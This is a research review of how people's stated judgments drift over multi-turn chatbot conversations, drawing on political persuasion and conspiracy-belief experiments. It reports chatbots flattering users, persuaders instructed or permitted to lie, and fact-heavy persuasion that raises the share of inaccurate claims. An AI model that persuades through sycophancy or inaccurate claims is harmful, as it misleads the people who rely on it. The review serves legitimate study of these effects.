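# How Human Judgments Drift Over Long Conversations with Language Models

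## What it means for a judgment to drift during a conversation

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text and can converse in ordinary language. People use these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). People often ask chatbots about questions on which they already lean some way, such as whether to change jobs, whether a tax is fair, or what a house is worth. After exchanging several messages, they may lean differently.

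Drift is a change in a person's stated judgment over one or more such conversations. It can go in any direction, toward the truth or away from it. Most researchers study it by asking for a rating before a chat and again afterwards. Comparing the two ratings shows how far the judgment moved but not how it changed during the chat, so it is hard to tell what caused the change or whether a shorter chat would have led to a different judgment.

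### How a conversation builds on itself

A chat feels like talking with someone who remembers because the software sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells software developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so the software has to resend those messages to turn separate requests into a conversation. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Context windows*, describes the same cycle. At each turn the model takes in the whole conversation so far plus the newest message and generates a reply, which then becomes part of the input for the next turn.

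Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should buy a flat or keep renting. At first, the model's input contains only her question. After the model answers, she mentions that her parents always regretted renting. The second reply then depends on her question, the first answer and the remark about her parents. By the tenth reply, the input contains ten of her messages and nine of the model's.

Very long chats are more complicated because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a chat exceeds that limit, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, so the model may be working from a shortened version of an opening that the person remembers well. At other times, the model may have the full text of an opening that the person has forgotten.

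Both the person and the model can change during a conversation. The person picks up arguments and has second thoughts. The model learns nothing permanent from the chat, but its replies depend on a growing text that includes its own earlier replies. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how models' earlier answers shape their later ones.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in the stated beliefs of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. But *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked the distance between a test model and a reference model over many rounds and found that it did not keep growing.

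The gap between a person's view and a chatbot's can shrink because either one moves, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show whose view drifted. Say a woman starts at 40 on a 0–100 scale of agreement while the chatbot argues from 90. At the end she is at 45 and its replies amount to about 60. The gap has shrunk by 35 points, from 50 to 15, but she has moved only 5. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) recorded both sides of debates on controversial topics and found that the people barely moved while the chatbot moved a good way towards them. From here on, "drift" alone means movement of the person.

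### Turns, ratings and comparison groups

A turn is one message from the person and the model's reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) count turns this way in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and the political conversations in their first study lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Jiang and colleagues call the same unit an exchange, and use "human turn" for two successive messages from the person with one reply in between. A session is one continuous conversation, which ends when the person leaves or starts a new chat. Sessions in experiments are often short. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of flattering and unflattering chatbots, averaged 3.41 exchanges per discussion.

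In a before-and-after design, researchers record the judgment once before the conversation and once after it, with nothing in between. They often want to know whether the person moved the way the model was arguing, and for that they need a sign as well as a size. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, use a measure they call the persuasion delta:

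persuasion delta = (rating after − rating before) × s

Here s is +1 when the model argues for the claim and −1 when it argues against it. In their experiments, the model argued for the claim if the person started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. Someone who went from 40 to 55 has a delta of 15. Someone who went from 70 to 62 has a delta of 8, because the model was arguing against the claim. Someone who went from 70 to 75 has a delta of −5.

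A delta of 15 may not be an effect of the conversation, because people often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Extreme first answers also tend to be followed by less extreme ones, a pattern called regression toward the mean. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes flight instructors who noticed that trainees did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after a scolding for a rough one. The instructors concluded that scolding works and praise does harm, but the landing after an unusually good or bad one tends to be closer to average whatever the instructor says.

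The persuasion delta has the same problem. If the model argues for a higher rating with everyone who starts low and a lower rating with everyone who starts high, ordinary regression toward the middle will look like persuasion. To account for this, a control group answers the same questions without having the conversation under study. In Moore and colleagues' control condition, a participant might rate the claim that social media are making people stupid, chat about whether dogs are better than cats, then rate the claim about social media again. If the average delta were 3 in the control group and 15 in the persuasion group, the conversation would account for the difference of 12.

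The control group's task also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, which cancels out any effect of chatting itself. Conlon and Schwardmann had theirs decide without any chat, which suits their question of whether consulting a chatbot changes decisions at all.

### Three routes to the same answer

A trajectory is the series of judgments a person gives during a conversation, for instance after every message from the model. For example, three hypothetical people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, might each rate a claim at 40 and then spend four turns with a chatbot that argues for it.

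| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Change from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | +15 |
| Ben | 40 | 44 | 48 | 51 | 55 | +15 |
| Chloe | 40 | 70 | 62 | 57 | 55 | +15 |
| Average | 40 | 56.3 | 55 | 54.3 | 55 | +15 |

Ana, Ben and Chloe all have a persuasion delta of 15, so a before-and-after comparison doesn't show how differently their ratings changed. Ana's rating changed after the first reply and stayed the same for the other three turns. Ben's changed a little on each turn. Chloe's rose 30 points and then fell by 15.

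A rule meant to restrain the chatbot's influence might end each session after two turns. This limit would not change Ana's final judgment, which would still be 55. It would reduce Ben's movement from 15 points to 8, leaving him at 48. It would increase Chloe's movement by 7 points, leaving her at 62.

The averages in the bottom row of the table can also mislead. The average is 55 after two turns and again after four. A trial that compared two-turn with four-turn chats among people like these, and reported only the averages, would find that the limit had no effect, although it changed the outcome for two people out of three. The averages also follow a path much like Ana's, so they would suggest that nearly all the change happens at the first reply, as it does for her but not for Ben.

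The arithmetic assumes that the first two turns would go the same way with or without a limit. They might not, because someone who knows that the chat is about to end may raise her main objection sooner. Researchers have to test actual limits to find out. They also have to ask for ratings during the conversation to see how judgments change from turn to turn, though asking may change the answers.

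### What might move a person

The most obvious candidate is the supply of arguments. A chatbot can produce more arguments than a human opponent, produce them faster, and adapt each reply to the objection it has just received. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it was limited to human message lengths and writing speeds, and the newer chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made about two fact-checkable claims per message. Tailoring replies to the user's personal details seems to matter less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), it added less than half a percentage point of persuasion on average.

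Anchoring is the tendency of a person's later judgment to move toward the first figure or answer they see. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* recounts the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Figures that aren't random can also anchor people. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that pathology experts gave an AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, though some of that weight may reflect a sensible use of advice.

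Long conversations may also tire people. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, describe decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards choices that take less mental effort, which in a chat could mean accepting an answer instead of checking it. Researchers disagree about whether the effect is real. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of financial analysts whose forecasts became less accurate on busy days, but Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no evidence of it in the medical judgments of staff on a telephone advice line.

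Repeating a claim turn after turn might make a person more likely to believe it, even without any new reason. Moore and colleagues built a persuader that only restates one sentence, but they tested it on simulated people, and it worked in some simulations but not in others. Their test therefore doesn't show how much repetition sways a real person in a chat.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that if a chatbot picks examples to fit what the user already believes, and the user takes them for a fair sample, the user will grow more confident without getting any closer to the truth. Conlon and Schwardmann tested a chatbot that was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it favoured the user's initial leaning. Still, the decisions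 of people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than in the group without a chat (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread), perhaps because the chatbot also mentioned things they had not thought of.

### Drift is not the same as error

Error is the distance between a judgment and the truth, so it exists only where there is a truth to compare with. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe were each estimating a percentage, and all three started at 40 and finished at 55. If the right answer was 60, their error fell from 20 points to 5. If it was 30, the same drift raised their error from 10 points to 25. The effect of a turn limit on error also depends on the right answer. If it was 60, stopping after two turns would leave Chloe 2 points off, which is better than where she finished, and Ben 12 points off, which is worse.

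*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of a change in belief is a poor guide to whether the change is an improvement. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either against it or for it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model with its safeguards removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 0–100 scale and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so these similar changes mostly made beliefs more accurate in the first group and less accurate in the second.

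Drift can also improve a judgment when nobody has set out to persuade. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who consulted the ordinary, rather sycophantic chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer than people who had no chat. But many of the questions people discuss with chatbots, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, have no correct answer to check against, so researchers can measure drift on them but not error.

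Confidence can also change when an opinion doesn't. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* changed their numerical opinion in only about 37% of discussions, but their confidence rose by an average of 0.382 points on a five-point scale. Persuasion delta doesn't capture this change, so someone who starts and ends at 40 but becomes much surer of that opinion has a delta of zero.

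## A single persuasive conversation of up to ten turns

*Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, probably provides the largest body of evidence on how much one conversation can change someone's views. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, on subjects such as housing, immigration and tax.

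Each participant rated three statements about an issue on a 0–100 scale, explained their view in writing, and then chatted with a model instructed to move them toward a particular position. Afterwards they rated the same statements again. Chats could last from two to ten turns. Participants were paid even if they left after the second turn, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also found a clear effect, of 0.36 standard deviations, from a single open conversation about universal basic income.

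### What a conversation adds to a written message

Some participants in the Levers study read a 200-word argument instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the argument moved people 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did (both are OpenAI models). Conversations with the same models moved people further, by 2.94 points more for GPT-4o and 3.60 points more for GPT-4.5. The short text therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

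The other third could have several causes. People in a conversation read more, spend longer on the issue and put their own views into words, and the model can answer their objections. The experiments varied only some of these factors.

### Facts, accuracy and personal details

The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions for each conversation. The most basic was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views at length before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

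The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that led to more claims generally led to more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its strength is uncertain because there were only eight instructions to compare (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). In a broader analysis of all the randomised conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasive effect.

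Information density is the number of claims per conversation, not per message. A ten-turn chat with two claims in each reply has the same density as a four-turn chat with five in each. The measure therefore can't be used to determine whether people changed their views because each reply contained more claims or because there were more replies.

The advantage of the fact-heavy instruction also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The median conversation again lasted seven turns. In the first experiment, the instruction did no better overall than a plain request to persuade. With Claude Sonnet 4, it slightly raised the chatbot's effect on the share of people taking its side, from 18.5 to 19.2 percentage points. With GPT-4.1, it cut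 the effect from 17.1 to 12.7. Some models may already argue from facts without being told to, so the instruction would add little, but that doesn't explain why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate every claim, and 81% of the claims were rated more accurate than not. But with the fact-heavy instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

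The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, but this made it no more persuasive. That test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

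Personal details added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The researchers tried giving the model the person's initial rating and written explanation, training it on conversations that included participants' demographic and political details, and using those details to select its replies. No method added more than one point. However, even a model without this information could read everything the person typed during the chat, so the result shows only that knowing about someone in advance adds little, not that answering their objections as they raise them does.

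One part of the study comes closer to testing that kind of adaptation. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive given the conversation so far. With open-source models, this selection added 2.32 points. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation, but at 0.30 points per claim, those would account for only about 0.35 points. This calculation is rough, because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing instructions, but it suggests that the chosen replies were better in some way besides containing more claims, perhaps because they fit more closely with what the person had just written. With commercial models such as GPT-4o, the average gain was only 0.63 points.

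### AI against expert human persuaders

Skilled people can adapt their arguments too, so comparing them with an AI is another way to find out what the AI does differently. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which people or AIs tried to persuade 6,923 participants across 18,978 conversations. The AIs included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Participants didn't learn whether they were chatting with a person or an AI, and they could again leave after two turns or continue for up to ten.

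The first three experiments concerned British policy questions. The human persuaders had very different amounts of preparation:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
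| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

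The AI might have won because its arguments were better, because it tailored them more closely to each person, or because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. So the researchers added a condition in which the same kind of AI had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed.

Models don't reliably keep to a word count, so the researchers reset the target every day to correct for earlier overshooting or undershooting:

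next target = (goal − share collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

If the goal is 51 words and the first 40% of the data average 60, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. In the end, the limited AI averaged 55 words per message and took 92 seconds to reply.

Limiting the AI eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limited AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited one, and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People also rated the limited AI about 12 points lower, on a 0–100 scale, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much.

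The limited AI could still read and answer each objection, but that alone wasn't enough to put it ahead of well-prepared people. Its usual lead seems to come from how much it can write. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

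But quantity can't be the whole explanation. With a third of the claims, the limited AI kept about 70% of the unlimited AI's effect, so the first dozen claims must have been far more persuasive than the next 25. The coached debaters matched the limited AI's effect with even fewer claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five, compared with the limited AI's 12 or so. Perhaps the debaters chose better arguments or fitted them more closely to the other person, but the experiment can't show whether they did. A direct test of adaptation would need an AI that has no length limit but can't see the person's replies.

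The limit also made messages both shorter and slower. Shorter messages contain fewer claims, and slower ones give people time to think of objections, so either change could have reduced the AI's effect.

All these figures measure what people say they think. In the fourth experiment, people who chatted with the AI gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who chatted with professional canvassers, so the AI's advantage can extend to behaviour. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but in one of the experiments it was the least effective strategy for changing their behaviour.

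### Does a longer conversation move people further?

Neither the Levers study nor the contest with expert humans answers this question, because participants chose when to stop. One person may leave at turn three because she is already convinced. Another may stay for all ten turns because the arguments interest him, which may also make him easy to persuade. A third may stay because she disagrees with everything the model writes. If long chats went with large or small changes in opinion, the cause could be the kind of person who stays rather than the length of the chat.

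The comparison with a 200-word message avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to read or chat. But the two conditions differ in more than the number of turns. The unlimited AI in the contest with expert humans wrote 294 words per reply over 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words per conversation, which is more than nine times the length of the message.

That contest shows that the number of turns is a poor measure of how much persuasion someone has received. Conversations with the limited and unlimited AI lasted 6.4 and 6.5 turns, yet their effects differed by 4.2 points. The coached debaters matched the limited AI's effect in only 4.7 turns.

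No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to different numbers of turns with a persuasive chatbot. Moore and colleagues controlled the length but set it at four turns in nearly all their conversations. The closest substitute is *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which changed one feature at a time in conversations meant to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

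Participants described a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. The model summarized the belief in one sentence, and participants rated how likely it was to be true. In one experiment, 336 people then discussed the theory with the model over several turns, 364 read a single message the model wrote in response to their account, and 203 chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The single message still substantially reduced belief. In another experiment, halving the length of the model's replies made no substantial difference. The effect shrank markedly only when the model was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

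These results seem to conflict with the Levers study, where conversation was clearly more persuasive than a single message. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research that found no advantage for conversation over a single basic argument, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier studies with this result were smaller. The type of belief may also matter. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific claims, and participants in *Just the Facts* had already written theirs down, so the first message could address them directly. In a political discussion, a person's main objection may come out only after a few turns.

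The effect of shortening replies may depend on how much they are shortened. Costello and colleagues cut them by half, while the limit in the contest with expert humans cut them to about a fifth of their length. If the first claims in a reply matter most, removing the second half of a long reply might barely change its effect.

A proper test would randomly assign people to conversations of different lengths, such as two, five or ten turns. It would have to compare the groups as assigned, counting people who left the ten-turn group after three turns as part of that group. This gives an intention-to-treat effect and keeps the choice to leave from distorting the comparison. Some groups should also receive the same number of claims spread over different numbers of turns. Otherwise, a larger effect after ten turns might only reflect more information.

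### Arguing back

More turns could even work against the persuader, because they give the other person more chances to defend her view. As she explains why she disagrees, she may think of new reasons for her view and become more attached to it.

People seem to do less of this when they believe they are talking with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the participant started with. People who thought they were talking with an AI disagreed less openly, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and moved further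 toward the model's.

Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of changing a machine's. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its position as fixed in advance. The later experiments fit this explanation. Tomaino reports that participants argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage, when the researchers told them it could be persuaded or when they had the goal of persuading their partner. The AI label no longer helped when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

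In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. Neither substantially reduced the effect, though both might be expected to put people on their guard. People may still have seen no prospect of winning the debate, or the evidence may have been strong enough that arguing back didn't help them much.

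Reduced resistance might also explain part of the result with the limited AI. People rated it 7.5 points more human-like than the unlimited version. If they mistook it for a person more often, they may have argued back more, and some of the 4.2 points it lost could be due to that resistance rather than to the missing claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the unlimited AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate its claims and argue against them.

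### After the conversation

Most of the persuasive effect fades after the conversation ends. In the Levers study, 36% of the effect remained one month after one group of conversations with GPT-4o, and 42% remained after another. At those rates, an initial change of nine points would shrink to between three and four.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had talked with human experts or the AI five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy questions rated the same statements again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human experts' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The fading seems to slow down over time, since losing 60% of the remaining effect every month, as the one-month figures might suggest, would leave almost nothing after ten months. However,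 this comparison is between different studies with different models.

The lasting part of the effect suggests that the original change was sincere, since someone who raised her rating only to please the researchers would have little reason to give the higher answer months later. The follow-up also gives some reason to doubt that people accept an AI's claims without much thought. If they did, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, because attitudes that people change without careful evaluation tend to be less persistent. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect.

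A much smaller experiment seems to show the opposite of fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight situations on a nine-point scale of immorality, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, the participant spoke with a chatbot for five minutes, and it answered in text. In four of the chats, the chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below. The other four were about neutral topics. Participants rated each situation again after its chat, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

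When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and to 6.81 at the follow-up two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with 26 of the people who returned, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The changes between the chat and the follow-up, 0.17 and 0.23 points on a nine-point scale, were small and not statistically significant. The data therefore support a lasting effect more strongly than the growing effect described in the paper's abstract.

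Even the lasting effect could partly be regression toward the mean, because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale. The average rating after the neutral chats stayed at about 5.4, but drops among high first ratings could have cancelled rises among low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A larger study could test it directly by comparing moral and neutral chats among people who gave the same first rating.

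## Asking people for their belief after every message

To find out when people change their minds during a conversation, Moore and colleagues built PersuasionTrace, an online platform that asks people to rate a claim again after every message from the model. Between January and May 2026, 255 US adults each used it for one conversation with GPT-5. In a four-turn conversation, a person rated the claim six times: at the start, after each of the model's four messages, and at the end.

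The researchers told GPT-5 to argue only for its assigned side, allowed it to lie, and limited its messages to 300 characters, or about 50 words. The debaters in the contest with expert humans wrote about as much per message, so this was a much less wordy AI than the one that beat them. There were five groups of participants:

| Group | People | What they discussed | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | A topic unrelated to the claim they rated | 4 |
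| Standard | 32 | A claim from a set of debate topics | 4 |
| Personal | 106 | A decision in their own life | 2–10 |
| Audio | 24 | A debate topic, spoken aloud | 4 |
| Linked beliefs | 84 | Whether social media are making people stupid | 4 |

The persuasion delta, (b_post − b_pre) · s, also works for a single turn if b_pre is the previous rating and b_post the new one. Suppose a man starts at 42 and the model argues for the claim, so s is +1. His ratings after each of the four messages are 50, 48, 53 and 54. His deltas are 8, −2, 5 and 1, which add up to 12. A woman starts at 80 and the model argues against the claim, so s is −1. Her ratings are 58, 63, 66 and 65. Her first delta is (58 − 80) × −1, or 22, and the others are −5, −3 and 1, for a total of 15. Their totals are similar, but she moved 22 points after the first message and then went about a third of the way back.

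People in the standard, personal and audio groups moved significantly further in the model's direction than the control group. The control group had only nine people, but the published test results imply that their deltas varied only about a third as much as those in the other groups, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be chance. Nine people are still too few to measure precisely how far ratings move without persuasion. The researchers also filled the groups by quota, and filled some groups at different times, so the people in each group may have differed in other ways.

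### Two groups of trajectories

Moore and colleagues looked for patterns in the trajectories of the 84 people who discussed social media. For each person, they calculated the total movement in the model's direction after each message, leaving out the starting point, which is zero for everyone. They included the number of turns as another variable and rescaled all the variables so that each counted equally. Then they sorted the people into two groups using k-means, a method in which the researcher chooses the number of groups. It starts with two provisional average trajectories, assigns each person to the closer one, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nobody changes group.

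The ratings of 44 people barely changed. Their average delta was 0.039, or about 4 points on the 0–100 scale. The other 40 people had an average delta of 0.437, or about 44 points. Their ratings changed a lot early on, drifted partly back and then settled.

Chloe took this path in the opening example, where a two-turn limit would have increased her movement. But the average for 40 people may combine several kinds of path, as it did there.

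The two groups may not be two kinds of people, either. K-means will find two groups in almost any data if a researcher asks for two. Given the heights of 84 adults, it would return a short group and a tall group, even though most adults are near the middle. Moore and colleagues write that their groups mainly reflect how far people's beliefs moved overall, and that telling finer patterns apart will take more data. Each person also had only one conversation, so someone whose belief about social media barely moved might have moved a long way on school uniforms.

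Of the 84 people, 54 began with a rating of 65 or above, so the model argued against the claim with most of them. People with higher starting ratings were more likely to end up in the group that moved far, perhaps partly because they had more room to move. Someone who starts at 95 can fall 40 points further than someone who starts at 55.

Regression toward the mean may be another reason. Most of it would appear between the starting rating and the next one, so it would look like early persuasion. It can hardly account for an average drop of 44 points. But the 84 people were not compared with a control group that rated the same claim while discussing something else, so it is unknown how much regression contributed.

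### Appeals to credibility

Moore and colleagues also examined what kind of message persuaded people. They had GPT-5.1 score each of the persuader's messages from 0 to 2 on reasoning (logos), emotion (pathos) and the speaker's credibility (ethos). Then they fitted this equation:

delta = β₀ + β_L × logos + β_P × pathos + β_E × ethos + β_B × starting rating + error

Each β after the first is the difference in delta associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in its score, holding the other scores constant.

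In the standard group of 32 people, ethos was associated with less persuasion. A conversation one standard deviation higher in ethos had a delta about 10 points lower, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Logos and pathos had no clear relationship with persuasion. The researchers again found a negative relationship between ethos and persuasion in 750 debates that Salvi and colleagues had collected earlier (p = 0.031). Among the 84 people who discussed social media, however, pathos predicted who would move far, and ethos didn't.

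Ethos here means that speakers build their own credibility, for instance by mentioning 20 years in the field. Citing someone else's expertise usually doesn't count. People who suspect they are talking with an AI may doubt claims of personal experience.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. GPT-5 could respond to objections, so it may have appealed to its credibility more when people weren't persuaded. An experiment could test this by assigning the model either to use such appeals or to avoid them.

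Evidence from human arguments points in the opposite direction. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) analysed replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. They paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one, so the overall success rate was 50%. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility succeeded 57% of the time, and replies that added credibility to other appeals generally succeeded more often. Perhaps readers found appeals to credibility more believable because a person on a forum can have the experience she describes.

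### How repeated questions can change the answers

Asking someone six times in ten minutes how much she agrees with a claim may change her answers. The questions draw her attention to the claim. She may want to seem consistent, or she may guess that the researchers expect her to change. If she has just entered 60, she can also enter it again without thinking. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions may encourage people to settle on an answer.

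Survey research suggests that asking people for their opinion twice does little harm. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reran six political experiments with 13,163 US adults, comparing designs that measure each person's opinion more than once with designs that measure it only at the end. Repeated measurement made the effects look slightly smaller. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) had found little or no such bias in six earlier experiments.

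Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement in most cases because it gives more precise results. To detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, researchers need around 1,000 people if they measure opinions only afterwards, but 200 to 600 if they also measure them beforehand. However, repeating a question five times in one short chat might affect people more than repeating it once in a survey.

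Repeated questions had a larger effect in an experiment about a criminal trial. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Some participants judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set of four. Among those who judged piece by piece, the average final probability was 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. The order made no significant difference for those who judged after each set.

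Judging the evidence piece by piece therefore seems to have given the later evidence more weight. The same could happen in a chat if rating the claim right after each message leads people to give that message more weight. This would exaggerate the model's effect, while people's wish to be consistent with their earlier ratings would hide some of it.

Giving later evidence more weight isn't always a mistake. Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. From these answers, they calculated what each person should conclude under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Judgments made piece by piece generally matched the calculation, but judgments of whole sets of evidence sometimes didn't. When the defence came last, people judging the whole set put the probability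 of guilt at 50% on average, although their own answers implied 63%.

A control group can only partly solve the problem of repeated questions. The nine people in the PersuasionTrace control group rated their claim throughout the chat, so comparing them with the other groups cancels out any effect the questions have on their own. But the control group saw no arguments about the claim, so the comparison can't show whether frequent questions make arguments more or less persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to rate the claim after every message and others to rate it only before and after the chat, then compare their final ratings.

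### Ratings that don't move

A person's belief may also change without her rating changing. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each used an AI's help to answer 30 questions about grammar, travel planning and images. For each question, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to rely on it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 cases, the rating did not change. These ratings concern the AI's accuracy rather than a disputed claim, but interpreting them poses a similar problem.

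The researchers compared people's ratings with a benchmark based on Bayes' rule:

benchmark belief = (S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the starting belief, c is the number of correct answers so far, and f is the number of wrong ones. S is how firmly the person holds the starting belief, measured as a number of earlier answers. If someone starts at 70% with an S of 10 and then sees one wrong answer, her benchmark is 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%. If she lowers her rating only to 67%, she has moved about half as far as the benchmark.

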